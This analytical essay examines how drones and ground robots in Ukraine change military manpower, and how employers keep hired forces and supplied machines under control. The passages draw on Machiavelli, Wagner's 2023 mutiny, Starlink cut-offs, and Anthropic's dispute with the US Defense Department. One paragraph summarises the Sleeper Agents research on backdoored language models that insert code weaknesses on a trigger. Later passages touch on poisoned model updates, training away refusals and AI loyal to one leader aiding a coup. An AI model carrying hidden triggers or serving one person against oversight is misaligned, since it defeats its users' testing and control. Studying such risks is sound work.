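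Bad weather can still prevent drones from keeping watch. In November 2025, dense fog hampered Ukrainian reconnaissance around Pokrovsk for several days, and a column of Russian vehicles that drones would normally have destroyed used the fog to attack the city. A force that had replaced all its sentries with drones would have had few other ways to detect the attack.

### Striking, with and without guidance

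Drones also cause most casualties. Molloy attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to them, and the Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian think tank, about three-quarters of Russian ones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said aerial drones struck 77,000 targets in October 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian drones strike 77,000 Russian targets in October*. Such totals come largely from one of the warring armies, but nobody seriously disputes that drones have become the war's main weapon.

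Most small attack drones are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Pilots told CSIS that only 10 to 15 per cent of missions with cheap drones succeed. Jamming often cuts the radio link close to the target, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit. Final-approach guidance deals with both problems because the drone completes the flight by itself after the pilot confirms the target.

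CSIS reports that this guidance raises the hit rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that a unit can then often use one or two drones on a target that previously needed eight or nine. The drop in drones needed largely follows from the higher hit rate. At a 15 per cent hit rate, a unit needs between six and seven drones per hit on average, compared with 1.3 at 75 per cent. At those rates, a guided drone is cheaper per hit if it costs less than five times as much as an unguided one.

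The figures come from interviews, some with companies that sell the guidance, and a controlled trial might show a smaller gain. A hit also only means landing within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a drone may hit a tank without disabling it. Guidance would roughly double the success rate of highly skilled pilots, who already hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time, but might raise an ordinary pilot's fivefold.

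Final-approach guidance could therefore help most where good pilots are scarce, as they would be in a new militia. Soldiers can learn to use it in between half an hour and a day. But LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. That estimate is hard to reconcile with such short training unless much of the skill lies in getting a drone through jamming and bad weather to the right place, which final-approach guidance does not do.

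AI-guided drones were rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. CSIS found that people still made the decision to attack in every case, so the guided drones that succeeded were only partly autonomous.

### The people behind each drone

A drone can still need a large crew on the ground. Resilience Media, a defence technology publication, puts a typical first-person-view strike team at three to six people, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and someone to guard them. One of Molloy's interviewees described a larger crew for difficult missions, with a driver, a munitions specialist and a commander, as well as separate groups flying reconnaissance and signal-relay drones.

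RUSI, a British defence think tank, counts only the operators. It describes one operator per drone as the best case, which Ukraine often achieves, and says that several people usually run one machine. Older large military drones can require 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance and targeting crews. Cheap drones therefore need far fewer people per aircraft, but an army flies far more of them.

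Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* reports that Ukraine's whole drone programme has about 80,000 people and an estimated 25,000 to 40,000 active combat pilots, or two to three people for every pilot. The staffing list for Russia's Rubicon drone units in Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* includes 124 people who are not pilots: a maintenance company of 46, an ordnance platoon of 26, a support platoon of 25, a signal platoon of 15 and a medical section of 12.

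Autonomy has begun to reduce the number of pilots that drone units need. Heavy bomber drones often fly for more than 25 minutes each way, and the pilot has little to do for most of that time. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for only a few minutes to line up its strike. A five-bomber raid could then need one pilot instead of five. People must still load, launch and repair the aircraft, so the whole crew shrinks by much less than four-fifths.

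### Carrying supplies

Ground robots have spread faster in supply work than in any other task. Ukraine's forces ran 2,900 ground-robot missions in November 2025, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Carry Out 24,500 Missions This Year* (2026). *Robots at work* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. Ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units have some incentive to log every trip because each successful mission earns them points to spend on equipment, but the system also verifies missions.

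Drones can hit almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front, so trucks bring supplies to distribution points in the rear and ground robots carry them the rest of the way. A robot usually carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to *Machines instead of people* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Robots handle roughly 80 per cent of Ukraine's front-line logistics, according to Small Wars Journal, and Bidochko reports that they make up to 90 per cent of deliveries in one regiment. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion devoted to ground robots, monthly deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later.

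Nearly all of this is remote piloting, so the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. Ground robots rarely travel faster than 15 kilometres an hour, so a single trip can take hours of continuous control, and a lost video link can leave a robot stuck in a crater. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, concludes that ground robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, because each still has an operator.

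Armies lose many robots. Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 4,073 Russian ground robots destroyed or disabled between January and 23 November 2026 (Fraza, *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів*, 2026). UNIAN gives a price range of $1,000 to $64,000 per robot, so losses on this scale are a serious expense for a small force.

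Ukraine's General Staff used a model in 2024 to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. This is the clearest labour saving in supply work, but it comes from having fewer dead and wounded to replace, so an army with few casualties would gain less.

### Evacuating the wounded

Drones have made it almost impossible to evacuate the wounded quickly near the front. In Euromaidan Press' *The death of the golden hour* (2025), the chief surgeon of Ukraine's medical forces said that using any armoured vehicle for evacuations had become practically impossible. Robots are harder to spot, and commanders can accept losing them. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots on the way to him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre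 mission.

Claims about how often ground robots evacuate the wounded differ widely. Molloy writes that only ground robots carry out casualty evacuation. The 3rd Assault Brigade says this is true of its own evacuations. However, RBC-Ukraine's *Україна першою у світі вивела на фронт робота під керуванням ШІ* (2026) reports that robots carry out at most 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations at the front, and that most of the wounded still leave on foot or by armoured vehicle, car, quad bike or motorcycle.

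Molloy's claim is almost certainly too broad, since Bidochko also mentions soldiers who had to walk up to 25 kilometres to or from their positions. Robots are probably the normal means of evacuation in a few well-equipped brigades and uncommon elsewhere. RBC-Ukraine gives no source for its figure, so the exact share is uncertain. One military intelligence unit, Artan, used robots to evacuate 45 soldiers and deliver 41 tonnes of supplies in the summer of 2026, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026).

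Medics still have to treat the wounded, and someone usually has to lift an unconscious soldier onto the machine. A platoon commander quoted by UNIAN said some of the wounded refuse to travel this way.

### Taking a position

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones and no infantry. People steered all the machines remotely. The machines destroyed the positions, and the surviving robots returned behind Ukrainian lines.

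In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that ground robots and drones had taken an enemy position by themselves, and that the soldiers in it had surrendered without any Ukrainian losses. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* notes that he did not specify the operation. RAND treats the capture as a milestone but expects robots to support infantry for the foreseeable future. Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks and cannot climb, jump or wade as people can, and most need a control link that jamming, terrain or a cut cable can break.

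A much larger attack failed in the autumn. A Russian unit released footage that it said showed 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking near Lyman without infantry, and Russia claimed to have destroyed them all. In *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers* (2026), Forces News accepts that the attack failed and thinks it was the first by a platoon-sized robot force. The details come mostly from the Russian side, which had reason to advertise a victory, but they show that Ukraine was still experimenting with robot assaults nearly two years after Lyptsi.

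Assaults also make up very little of what ground robots do. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, 2 per cent of their tasks are combat and about 95 per cent are supply and evacuation. Tencore has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to Ukraine's forces. Its co-founder said that "a very small number" were fighting, but that the number of combat missions was growing every month (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*).

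Robots seem more useful in an attack when they work alongside soldiers. In fieldwork described by Defense One (2025), the RUSI analyst Jack Watling found that Ukrainian forces preferred to support assaults with armed ground robots, which can keep firing from exposed places. Troops then moved into the captured territory, and robots brought them materials to build defences. This saves lives during the assault but still requires infantry.

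### Holding it

A single armed ground robot has held a position that would otherwise have needed infantry. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called this the country's first fully robotic defence. The robot cost between $10,000 and $30,000. Small Wars Journal reports that its battery and ammunition limited what it could do. Someone had to keep it supplied, and soldiers held other parts of the front.

Ukrainians disagree about how far this can go. An official at Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, told CEPA, an American think tank, that robots can patrol and hold positions. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, was more cautious and thought they could cut the need for front-line infantry by as much as 30 per cent in 2026. The former commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhnyi considers the technology insufficient to replace people at scale, according to Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's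 robot army will be crucial in 2026*. One reason given in the article is that soldiers have to clear out small groups of Russians who slip past the defences into a town. According to an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Ukraine also needs soldiers to clear trenches and hold ground.

Drones can stop an enemy from using ground that nobody occupies. Molloy describes zones 5 to 15 kilometres deep in which constant observation and attack make movement deadly. A small force could keep an army out of an area this way for some time, but it would not necessarily hold the area, because it may be unable to live, move or collect anything there either. Biletskyi's estimate, which comes from the corps that uses ground robots most aggressively, seems a reasonable upper limit for what machines could replace in 2026.

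### Searching and guarding people

Soldiers who control an area have to search houses, check people's identities, detain some people and protect others. There is very little evidence of machines doing any of this. Drones with cables can search buildings and basements, but their crews are mainly looking for enemies to attack. Artan's robots have transported captured Russian soldiers, and the soldiers who surrendered in April did so to machines, but in both cases the people had already stopped resisting.

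A drone can watch a street and threaten the people in it, but it has much more trouble opening a cupboard, questioning a witness or holding a prisoner without killing him. Drones have frightened and killed civilians near the front in Ukraine, where the Egmont Institute cites nearly 400 verified deaths from short-range drones by April 2025. Those attacks fall within Mann's striking radius. Searching and guarding belong to his control radius, where force directs everyday life, and there is almost no sign from Ukraine that machines can take over that work.

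### Maintaining equipment

Machines have increased the maintenance an army needs. Molloy calls this a paradox of supply, because drones and robots reduce the danger to the people who bring supplies but greatly increase the technical support required. Batteries need charging, software needs updating, and vehicles come back damaged. When supplies or repairs stop, a unit can lose its reconnaissance and its defence against enemy drones within hours. Rubicon's maintenance company has separate platoons for quadcopters and fixed-wing drones, a 3D-printing laboratory and a team for electronic warfare equipment. People still do all this repair work, and a private army would have to hire them.

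### General-purpose robots

Ukraine's robots are mostly specialised vehicles. A general-purpose robot with hands might also take over searching, loading and repairs. Public demonstrations are increasingly sophisticated, and some show robots crossing difficult terrain. But RAND warns that performing for a camera in a controlled environment is very different from crossing broken ground under fire.

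In a demonstration, nobody tries to destroy the robot or jam its signals. A long job also requires each action to be very reliable. Suppose a robot performed each action correctly 95 per cent of the time. If errors were independent and impossible to correct, it would complete a twenty-action job correctly only 36 per cent of the time.

Warehouses and workshops are much more like the settings of robot demonstrations than a battlefield is. If general-purpose robots learn to load drones and change batteries there, they could replace some of the crew behind the front well before they could replace infantry.

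### Which tasks still need people

| Task | Usual control of the machines in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Remote piloting, with some automatic flight | Interpret what the cameras show and cover for drones in bad weather |
| Striking | Remote piloting, sometimes with automatic final approach | Choose targets, fly most of the route, prepare and launch drones |
| Carrying supplies | Remote piloting, with trials of automatic driving | Load, steer and recover robots |
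| Evacuating the wounded | Remote piloting | Treat and often carry the wounded |
| Taking a position | Remote piloting, in a few operations | Make nearly all captures of ground |
| Holding a position | Remote piloting, in isolated cases | Hold most of the line and clear out infiltrators |
| Searching and guarding | Hardly any use, apart from moving prisoners | Nearly all of it |
| Maintaining equipment | Little or none | Nearly all of it |

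Machines have so far done more to save soldiers' lives than to reduce the labour that fighting requires. Many people now work in basements and workshops instead of on the front line, and an army can fill these jobs with technicians and pilots who would make poor infantry. A private force could therefore strike with far fewer people in danger, but it would still need a substantial workforce to keep striking, and soldiers or police to control a town.

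How much that workforce shrinks will depend largely on how many machines one person can supervise. Lasar's Group has reached five bombers per pilot for part of a flight. The Ukrainian officer who led the October supply trial expects that one operator will coordinate several ground robots in future, but Bidochko reports that each additional drone still generally requires another operator.

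## Whom an army obeys: hired soldiers and machines

A force that needs fewer people has fewer who can disobey, and disobedience has always been one of the main risks of hiring soldiers. A customer can sue a builder who walks off the job, but an employer whose soldiers walk off or refuse to leave usually has only other soldiers to send after them.

Hired fighters desert when the danger outweighs the wage. They bargain, often just before a battle, when their employer has no time to find replacements. They loot, and sometimes they turn on their employer. No pay schedule prevents all of this, because soldiers paid in advance can leave with the money, and soldiers who are owed wages may mutiny. In November 1576, unpaid troops of the Spanish army in the Low Countries sacked Antwerp and killed thousands, which pushed provinces that had stayed loyal to Spain into an alliance with the rebels. Those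 troops served a king, so state armies have this problem too. Regular pay does not always prevent mutiny either, and many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857 although the Company paid them regularly.

### Machiavelli's argument against captains

Niccolò Machiavelli, who had organised a citizen militia for Florence, made the best-known case against hired soldiers in chapter 12 of *The Prince*. He thought that men would never be willing to die for an employer for a small wage, so mercenaries served happily in peacetime and ran when war came. He also argued that finding a better captain would not make the employer safe. A captain without ability would usually ruin him by losing, but he could not rely on able captains either, because "they will always aspire to their own greatness", by oppressing him or by attacking people he wanted to leave alone.

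Machiavelli anticipated the objection that any armed commander might behave this way. He replied that a prince should lead his army in person and a republic should send its own citizens, replacing the incompetent ones and using laws to restrain the able ones. One of his examples of a mercenary who turned on his employer was Francesco Sforza, whom Milan hired to fight Venice. Sforza beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, then allied with them against Milan and made himself its duke.

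Ability makes a captain dangerous because it raises his chance of seizing the state. As a rough illustration, suppose loyal service would bring him 100 over the rest of his career and seizing the state would bring 500. With a one in ten chance of success, he would expect 50 from an attempt, even before considering the risk of execution, so he stays loyal. A more gifted captain with a one in three chance would expect 167 and might try it. Rewarding loyal service more generously could keep him loyal, a remedy Machiavelli neglected.

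During the fifteenth century Venice and Milan increasingly kept captains under contract in peacetime and rewarded them with estates and pensions. Machiavelli was generalising from Florence, which did this less and was an unusually bad employer. De Re Militari's *Michael Mallett*, a review of Mallett's history *Mercenaries and Their Masters*, describes Florence as the major Italian state that had the weakest institutions and kept faith with its captains least, which made both sides suspicious.

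Machiavelli was also wrong about how mercenaries fought. Engelsberg Ideas' *Machiavelli's take on mercenaries* describes his view that captains preferred to march around avoiding the enemy, since a wounded man could not earn a living. He claimed that only one man died at the battle of Anghiari in 1440, after falling off his horse, but other accounts suggest hundreds of deaths. Kennedy (2006), in *Rethinking the Role of the Condottieri*, accepts that captains gained from long wars and high military spending, but finds that their battles could still be bloody. Machiavelli's own militia, his preferred alternative to mercenaries, fled from Spanish troops at Prato in 1512, and the Florentine republic fell soon afterwards.

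The dilemma still holds after these corrections, but in a weaker form. An able captain is dangerous when he has a reasonable chance of seizing something large, or when his employer is about to take away what he already has.

### Wagner's mutiny

Yevgeny Prigozhin was in the second position in June 2023. He had made his fortune in catering, with the Russian state as a major customer. From 2014 he financed Wagner, a private army that fought in eastern Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Its field commander, Dmitry Utkin, had served in Russian military intelligence. Russian law prohibits mercenary activity, and for years officials denied any connection with Wagner, so the government could use the force without answering for it.

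After the mutiny, President Vladimir Putin admitted that the state had fully financed Wagner. By his figures, it had paid 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in wages and bonuses in the year to May 2023. Another of Prigozhin's companies earned 80 billion roubles in the same period from feeding the army. Wagner also got heavy weapons and shells from the defence ministry, and most of its recruits from Russian prisons. It offered convicts freedom after six months at the front, which only the state could grant. At the start of 2023, American officials estimated that Wagner had 50,000 people in Ukraine, 40,000 of them convicts.

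Prigozhin therefore commanded a large army whose money, shells and recruits came through the government. In early 2023, while Wagner was fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, the defence ministry took over recruitment in the prisons. Prigozhin accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of starving his men of ammunition. In May he filmed himself beside rows of his dead fighters, shouting at both officials for shells, and threatened to pull out of Bakhmut, where the government needed his men. Wagner stayed and took the city later that month. By Prigozhin's count, 20,000 of its fighters had died.

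On 10 June Shoigu ordered all volunteer formations to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July, which would have taken Prigozhin's army from him but left him his company. Prigozhin refused, and Putin backed the order.

On 23 June Prigozhin alleged, without convincing evidence, that the ministry had attacked his camps, and announced a "march for justice". By the next morning his men controlled the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia ran much of the war in Ukraine. A column drove north and, according to Prigozhin, came within 200 kilometres of Moscow. It shot down several military aircraft and killed their crews, but hardly any troops on the ground tried to stop it. Putin called the march treason. That evening Wagner turned back under a deal announced by Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus. Prigozhin would move to Belarus, and prosecutors would drop the charges.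 Fighters who had stayed out of the mutiny could sign contracts with the ministry.

Within three weeks the ministry said it had collected more than 2,000 pieces of Wagner's equipment and 2,500 tonnes of its ammunition. On 23 August Prigozhin, Utkin and eight other people died when their plane crashed north-west of Moscow. American officials suspected an explosion on board. The Kremlin denied any part in it, and Putin later suggested that hand grenades had gone off inside the aircraft.

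Putin had soldiers of his own, as Machiavelli advised, but most of them stood aside for a day. Wagner's dependence on Putin did more to end the mutiny, because Prigozhin, like Wallenstein, had no other source of pay, supplies or legal protection. Prigozhin may never have wanted to rule, since he said he was marching against Shoigu and Gerasimov.

The Russian state then took direct charge of Wagner's African business, putting its forces under the defence ministry and military intelligence (Defence24, *Sahel without Western military. Who filled the void?*). In Mali, where Wagner had fought for the military government since late 2021, the ministry's Africa Corps formally replaced it in 2025. Scavo (2026), in *Nei deserti la Russia scopre i limiti del conflitto per procura*, puts the Corps's strength in Mali at 2,000 to 2,500 men.

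Direct control has probably made the force more obedient, but it has not made it more successful. In April 2026 the Africa Corps withdrew from Kidal, a northern city that Wagner had helped to capture in 2023. Ukraine's military intelligence said in September that the corps's commanders had to clear their operations with Moscow and so reacted too slowly to surprise attacks. Ukraine has good reason to belittle a Russian force, but the complaint is plausible. The same agency estimated that the corps had 6,180 people outside Russia in July, 1,500 more than in January. Garofalo (2026), in *Mounting Insurgent Pressure Tests Russia’s Africa Corps Strategy in Mali*, thinks the corps still has substantial combat power, including aircraft, but struggles to use it to gain lasting control of territory.

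How Mali pays for this is unclear. In *Russia's Bumpy Road to El Dorado*, Parens cites American intelligence reports that Wagner received about $10.8 million a month, but warns that few documents support such claims. He also finds that neither Wagner nor the Africa Corps obtained Mali's gold mines. allAfrica's *What Russia's Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) repeats a report that the corps escorts fuel convoys to Bamako, the capital, in return for mining concessions and gold-refining deals. Parens's account seems more reliable, because allAfrica got that report third-hand.

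If Wagner had consisted mostly of machines, Prigozhin would have needed working control of them instead of having to persuade thousands of men to drive towards their own capital. The march could not have begun if the ministry had held that control, but if Prigozhin had held it, the ministry could not have hoped that his men would change sides.

### Money, belief and the few people left

The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argued in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that a rebel group's starting resources determine who joins it. He compared groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, drawing on interviews with nearly 200 fighters and civilians. A leader with diamonds, drug money or a foreign sponsor can pay recruits at once, which attracts people who want quick rewards. A poor group can offer only promises, so it mostly gets people who believe in the cause or trust its leaders. Leaders cannot easily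 tell the two kinds of recruit apart, and in rich groups the opportunists crowd out the believers.

Weinstein found that groups with plenty of money abused civilians more. Uganda's National Resistance Army, which began with a few dozen men and depended on villagers for food, mostly disciplined its fighters. Renamo in Mozambique, which had Rhodesian and then South African backing, killed and robbed civilians on a huge scale. But Renamo also abducted many of its fighters, who were therefore not opportunists attracted by money. It may also have treated civilians badly because its sponsors supplied what it would otherwise have had to ask civilians for.

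The two explanations have opposite implications for a force of machines. If rich groups are abusive because of whom they recruit, a company that needs only 200 technicians and pilots can interview them all, and its wealth becomes much less of a problem. If they are abusive because they do not need the population's help, machines make the abuse worse, since they remove much of the remaining need for local recruits, porters and lookouts. Both mechanisms probably operate, but the second seems more important for a drone force, because careful hiring would improve only the conduct of the staff, and the owner could still order attacks on people whose cooperation he does not need.

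Belief also affects whether fighters stay under fire. In a short 2022 commentary on five articles about paramilitaries, mainly in Colombia and the former Yugoslavia, Mann complained that the articles paid too little attention to ideological paramilitaries, who had shown "remarkable resilience in combat". This is an expert's untested remark, but it fits the common observation that people endure more for a cause and their comrades than for a wage.

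Machines reduce the advantage that committed fighters have over hired ones. Robots have no morale, so a company without a cause could lose 50 ground robots in a week and the rest would still fight. Paid forces would therefore gain relative to committed ones in any task that machines can do. Commitment would still be an advantage among the people who remain. Drone crews work within range of enemy drones, and armies deliberately hunt them. After a colleague dies, a pilot who believes in the cause is more likely to carry on than a hired one, who can resign.

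Mann also criticized the articles for explaining how commanders funded themselves but not how ordinary members made a living. In a drone force, the ordinary members would include programmers and radio technicians who can find safe civilian jobs, so their employer would have to worry less about looting and more about resignations.

### Keys, networks, updates and models

A soldier can refuse an order because he distrusts the person giving it, but a drone will usually execute any valid command, whoever sent it. Control of a drone therefore belongs to whoever can send valid commands or block them.

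Access keys are secret codes that the control station uses to prove its identity and encrypt its signals. Someone who copies the keys may be able to command the machine, and an owner who loses them may be unable to use it. Many cheap drones have weak protection or none, so a new crew, including an enemy crew that captures one, can use them more easily.

The communications network carries the commands. Its operator can cut the link without knowing any of the keys. A fibre-optic cable or an automatic final approach avoids this for one flight, but a commander co-ordinating many units still needs some network.

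Software updates fix faults and help drones cope with new kinds of jamming, so a fleet that stops receiving them soon becomes less effective. The people who distribute updates can also add restrictions or hidden functions. In July 2025 unidentified hackers disrupted the servers that distributed modified software for the Russian army's Chinese-made DJI drones. The Russian developers said the software was unharmed but told users to disconnect their update terminals.

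An AI model's behaviour comes from training, not from instructions that an engineer can read line by line. Whoever trains it influences which tasks it will refuse and how it will behave in situations that nobody tested. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and a customer's own tests might not find it.

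Intruders and suppliers can both reach a machine through its communication links. In 2009 American officials discovered that insurgents in Iraq had been watching unencrypted video from US drones with software that cost $26, although they could not steer the aircraft. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, but after it reached Chechnya they found that someone had locked it remotely. A private army could lose the use of its expensive machines in the same way.

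### SpaceX and the war in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, operates the satellite internet service Starlink and a version for governments called Starshield. Ukraine's army has depended on them since the first weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022, and SpaceX was soon deciding where they would work. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, then corrected this because there had been no coverage there. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown in parts of the Kherson region at about the same time, while Ukrainian troops were advancing there. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

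Russia used Starlink too, without permission, through thousands of smuggled terminals. By late 2025 Russia's Rubicon units were using it to steer video-guided drones into moving vehicles on the main supply road to western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). The satellite link let these drones evade the jamming that stops ordinary ones. In early 2026 SpaceX began disconnecting terminals in the area that moved above a certain speed, while Ukrainian drones with Starshield access kept working.

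In February SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry went further and created a list of approved terminals, and every other terminal stopped working. An adviser to the ministry called the result a catastrophe for Russia and claimed that command of its troops had collapsed (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have*). At least one Ukrainian officer also lost the connection to two positions.

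Front-line officers were less impressed than the adviser. In Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, one said that assaults had slowed but not stopped, another had noticed no change, and a drone operator expected the cut-off to gain Ukraine only a few weeks. Thubron's *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* lists substitutes available to Russia, such as fibre-optic lines and radio bridges, none as fast or convenient as Starlink. Russia also looked for civilians in Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names.

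Eight months later, speed limits affected Ukraine too. On 14 October 2026 its command reported that drones were losing their Starshield connection above 160 kilometres an hour, and several operations failed. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, and the day after that it rose again. Krasnolutska reports in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops* that the limits weakened Ukraine's defence against Russia's jet-powered attack drones. The limits ended on 24 October, when Ukraine measured stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour.

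A supplier can use a speed limit to disconnect fast interceptors and long-range drones while leaving headquarters and slow ground robots connected. This lets it stop one kind of operation without cutting off the customer's whole army.

Nobody has established who ordered the limits. News reports at first blamed the White House. According to Sözcü's *Washington-Kiev Hattındaki uydu krizinde yeni gelişme*, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy called them retaliation by Donald Trump and Musk for Ukraine's refusal to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Trump denied giving the order, and CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* reports that Musk was behind it. Musk spent about ten days pointing to the US government. He then wrote that SpaceX had simply enforced its terms, according to Zoria's (2026) *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*. Mint's *Who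 ordered Starlink speed restrictions on Ukraine?* quotes his complaint that Ukraine had used the service for "offensive drone strikes to kill people". Trump said he had asked Musk to ease the limits.

On any of these accounts, people outside Ukraine decided which of its drones could fly. Ukraine recovered the service partly because its president could appeal to Washington, and because American politicians from both parties criticised the restrictions. A militia or a mercenary company would have had far less influence. Russia's experience suggests that such a group could probably have kept fighting, but with slower and clumsier communications.

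### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

SpaceX has to provide its service continuously, so the company can cut it off at any moment. An AI company can hand over a finished model that runs on the customer's computers. This difference became central to the dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

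American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about who would set the limits than about any planned operation.

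On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either use emergency powers to compel it or declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from defence contracts. Together, the threats treated the company as both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, giving the department up to six months to change suppliers.

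A department memorandum warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined that claim in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it, and could not see what users asked it. The two prohibitions were only contractual promises, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Each new version was a newly trained model, which the department and its contractors tested before use.

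The government then stopped relying on the possibility of a remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned replacement. Lin found nothing to suggest that it would, and noted that many software suppliers could do the same to their customers. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

The government had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company challenged that designation in a different court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority opinion, which ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes at length, held that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the department could reasonably fear the company would design the model to refuse work the department considered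 authorised and necessary. The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad motives. In the dissent, quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

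Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, reasonably argues in the department's defense that an army cannot plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. But that is a reason to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help the department do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the appeals court's reasoning could reach much further, and asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills would also count as a risk.

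The two rulings largely agree on the technical facts. Anthropic has no live control over a model it has delivered, but it shaped that model's behaviour beforehand and would train the next one. A private army could depend less on the developer by downloading a published model and running it on its own computers. Nobody could then withdraw the model, and the army could try to train away any refusals. But the army would have to find hidden faults itself, without the department's testing staff.

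### Fewer people to trust

Machines solve much of the old problem of keeping hired soldiers obedient. They do not demand back pay, loot, or compare an emperor's offer with Wallenstein's. An employer who needs only a small staff to run them can pay those people well and vet each one. He can also give the machines orders that soldiers might refuse, which is why an AI loyal to a single leader could make a coup easier.

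Each person who remains when machines replace soldiers becomes more dangerous. A deserter from an army of 10,000 takes a rifle with him, but a dishonest administrator might hand over the whole fleet. Suppose ten people can each issue any command, and each has a 2 per cent chance of selling that access. If they act independently, the chance that at least one sells is about 18 per cent. If every important command needs two of them, the chance that at least two sell is 1.6 per cent. This is a good reason to require joint approval, but people who share a grievance do not act independently, as when the forty-seven officers at Pilsen signed their oath together.

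Suppliers pose a different danger from Machiavelli's captains. Sforza wanted Milan, and Prigozhin could send a column towards Moscow. SpaceX and Anthropic restricted what their customers could do, or tried to, without taking over their armies. A supplier's power is normally a veto, and a company that has other customers and answers to a court has reasons to use it sparingly. But governments can force the company's decision, so an army that buys from a foreign company partly depends on that company's government. An intruder who stole the keys, or a supplier who sabotaged an update, could come closer to what the captains did by turning the weapons on their owner.

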